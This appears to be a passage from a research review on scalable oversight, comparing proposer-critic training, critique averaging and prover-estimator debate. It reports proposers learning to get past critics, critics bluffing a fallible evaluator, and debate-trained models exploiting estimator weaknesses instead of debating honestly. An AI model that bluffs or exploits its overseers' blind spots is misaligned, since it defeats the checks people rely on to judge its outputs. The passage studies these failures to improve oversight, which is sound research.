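This may be partly because choosing the best of 20 solutions doesn't give the proposer time to adapt to the critic. In a long training run it can adapt, as it did in Wu and colleagues' experiments. On biographies, their proposer eventually got past a frozen critic's objections about 81% of the time, compared with about 60% for a critic that kept learning.

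The critics' instructions may also matter. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, so they attacked from the start. The critics in Google DeepMind's main runs often conceded early on and became more combative through training. A frozen critic that kept conceding would help little. The researchers don't describe their frozen critics in detail, so this is only a guess.

Arcadia Alignment's estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic. Its critics had no private reasoning, and they often announced several flaws, realised that these were not flaws and only then found a real one, by which time the evaluator had reason to distrust them. With training or private reasoning, a critic might check an objection before making it.

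A follow-up analysis suggests an alternative that takes fewer resources than training the critic. The analysis averaged the evaluator's scores over several critiques instead of selecting the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect on accuracy, while selecting the most damaging critique added little except on programming problems with replies. Averaging makes it harder for a single successful bluff to decide the reward, but it won't help if most of the critiques contain the same mistake. It also doesn't stop a proposer from learning, over a long training run, what the critics usually miss.

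The evidence that adding a critique helps is fairly good, at least on tasks with checkable answers. The case for training the critic rests mostly on Google DeepMind's preliminary runs and on Wu and colleagues' experiments, in which a critic couldn't earn reward by bluffing. When a fallible evaluator is the only check on a critic, more training can improve either its objections or its ability to bluff.

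### A protocol with better guarantees

Prover-estimator debate has stronger theoretical guarantees than the simple exchange between a proposer and a critic. Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on it, using questions about stories, in *When Debate Fails*. Two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model played the prover and the estimator, and larger models checked the simplest claims at the end.

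The estimator's penalty for each subclaim was the squared difference between its probability and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). The prover earned reward for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers. Both incentives follow the theory fairly closely, but the models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that revealed very little, instead of learning to debate honestly and informatively.

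Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at the optimum don't guarantee that gradient-based training will reach it. This is plausible and consistent with the theorems, but a 1-billion-parameter model is a poor test of whether training can work. The estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training, and the prover received at most 20 updates. Guan and Hou argue that the small scale doesn't fully explain the failure, but they would need runs with much more capable models to show this.
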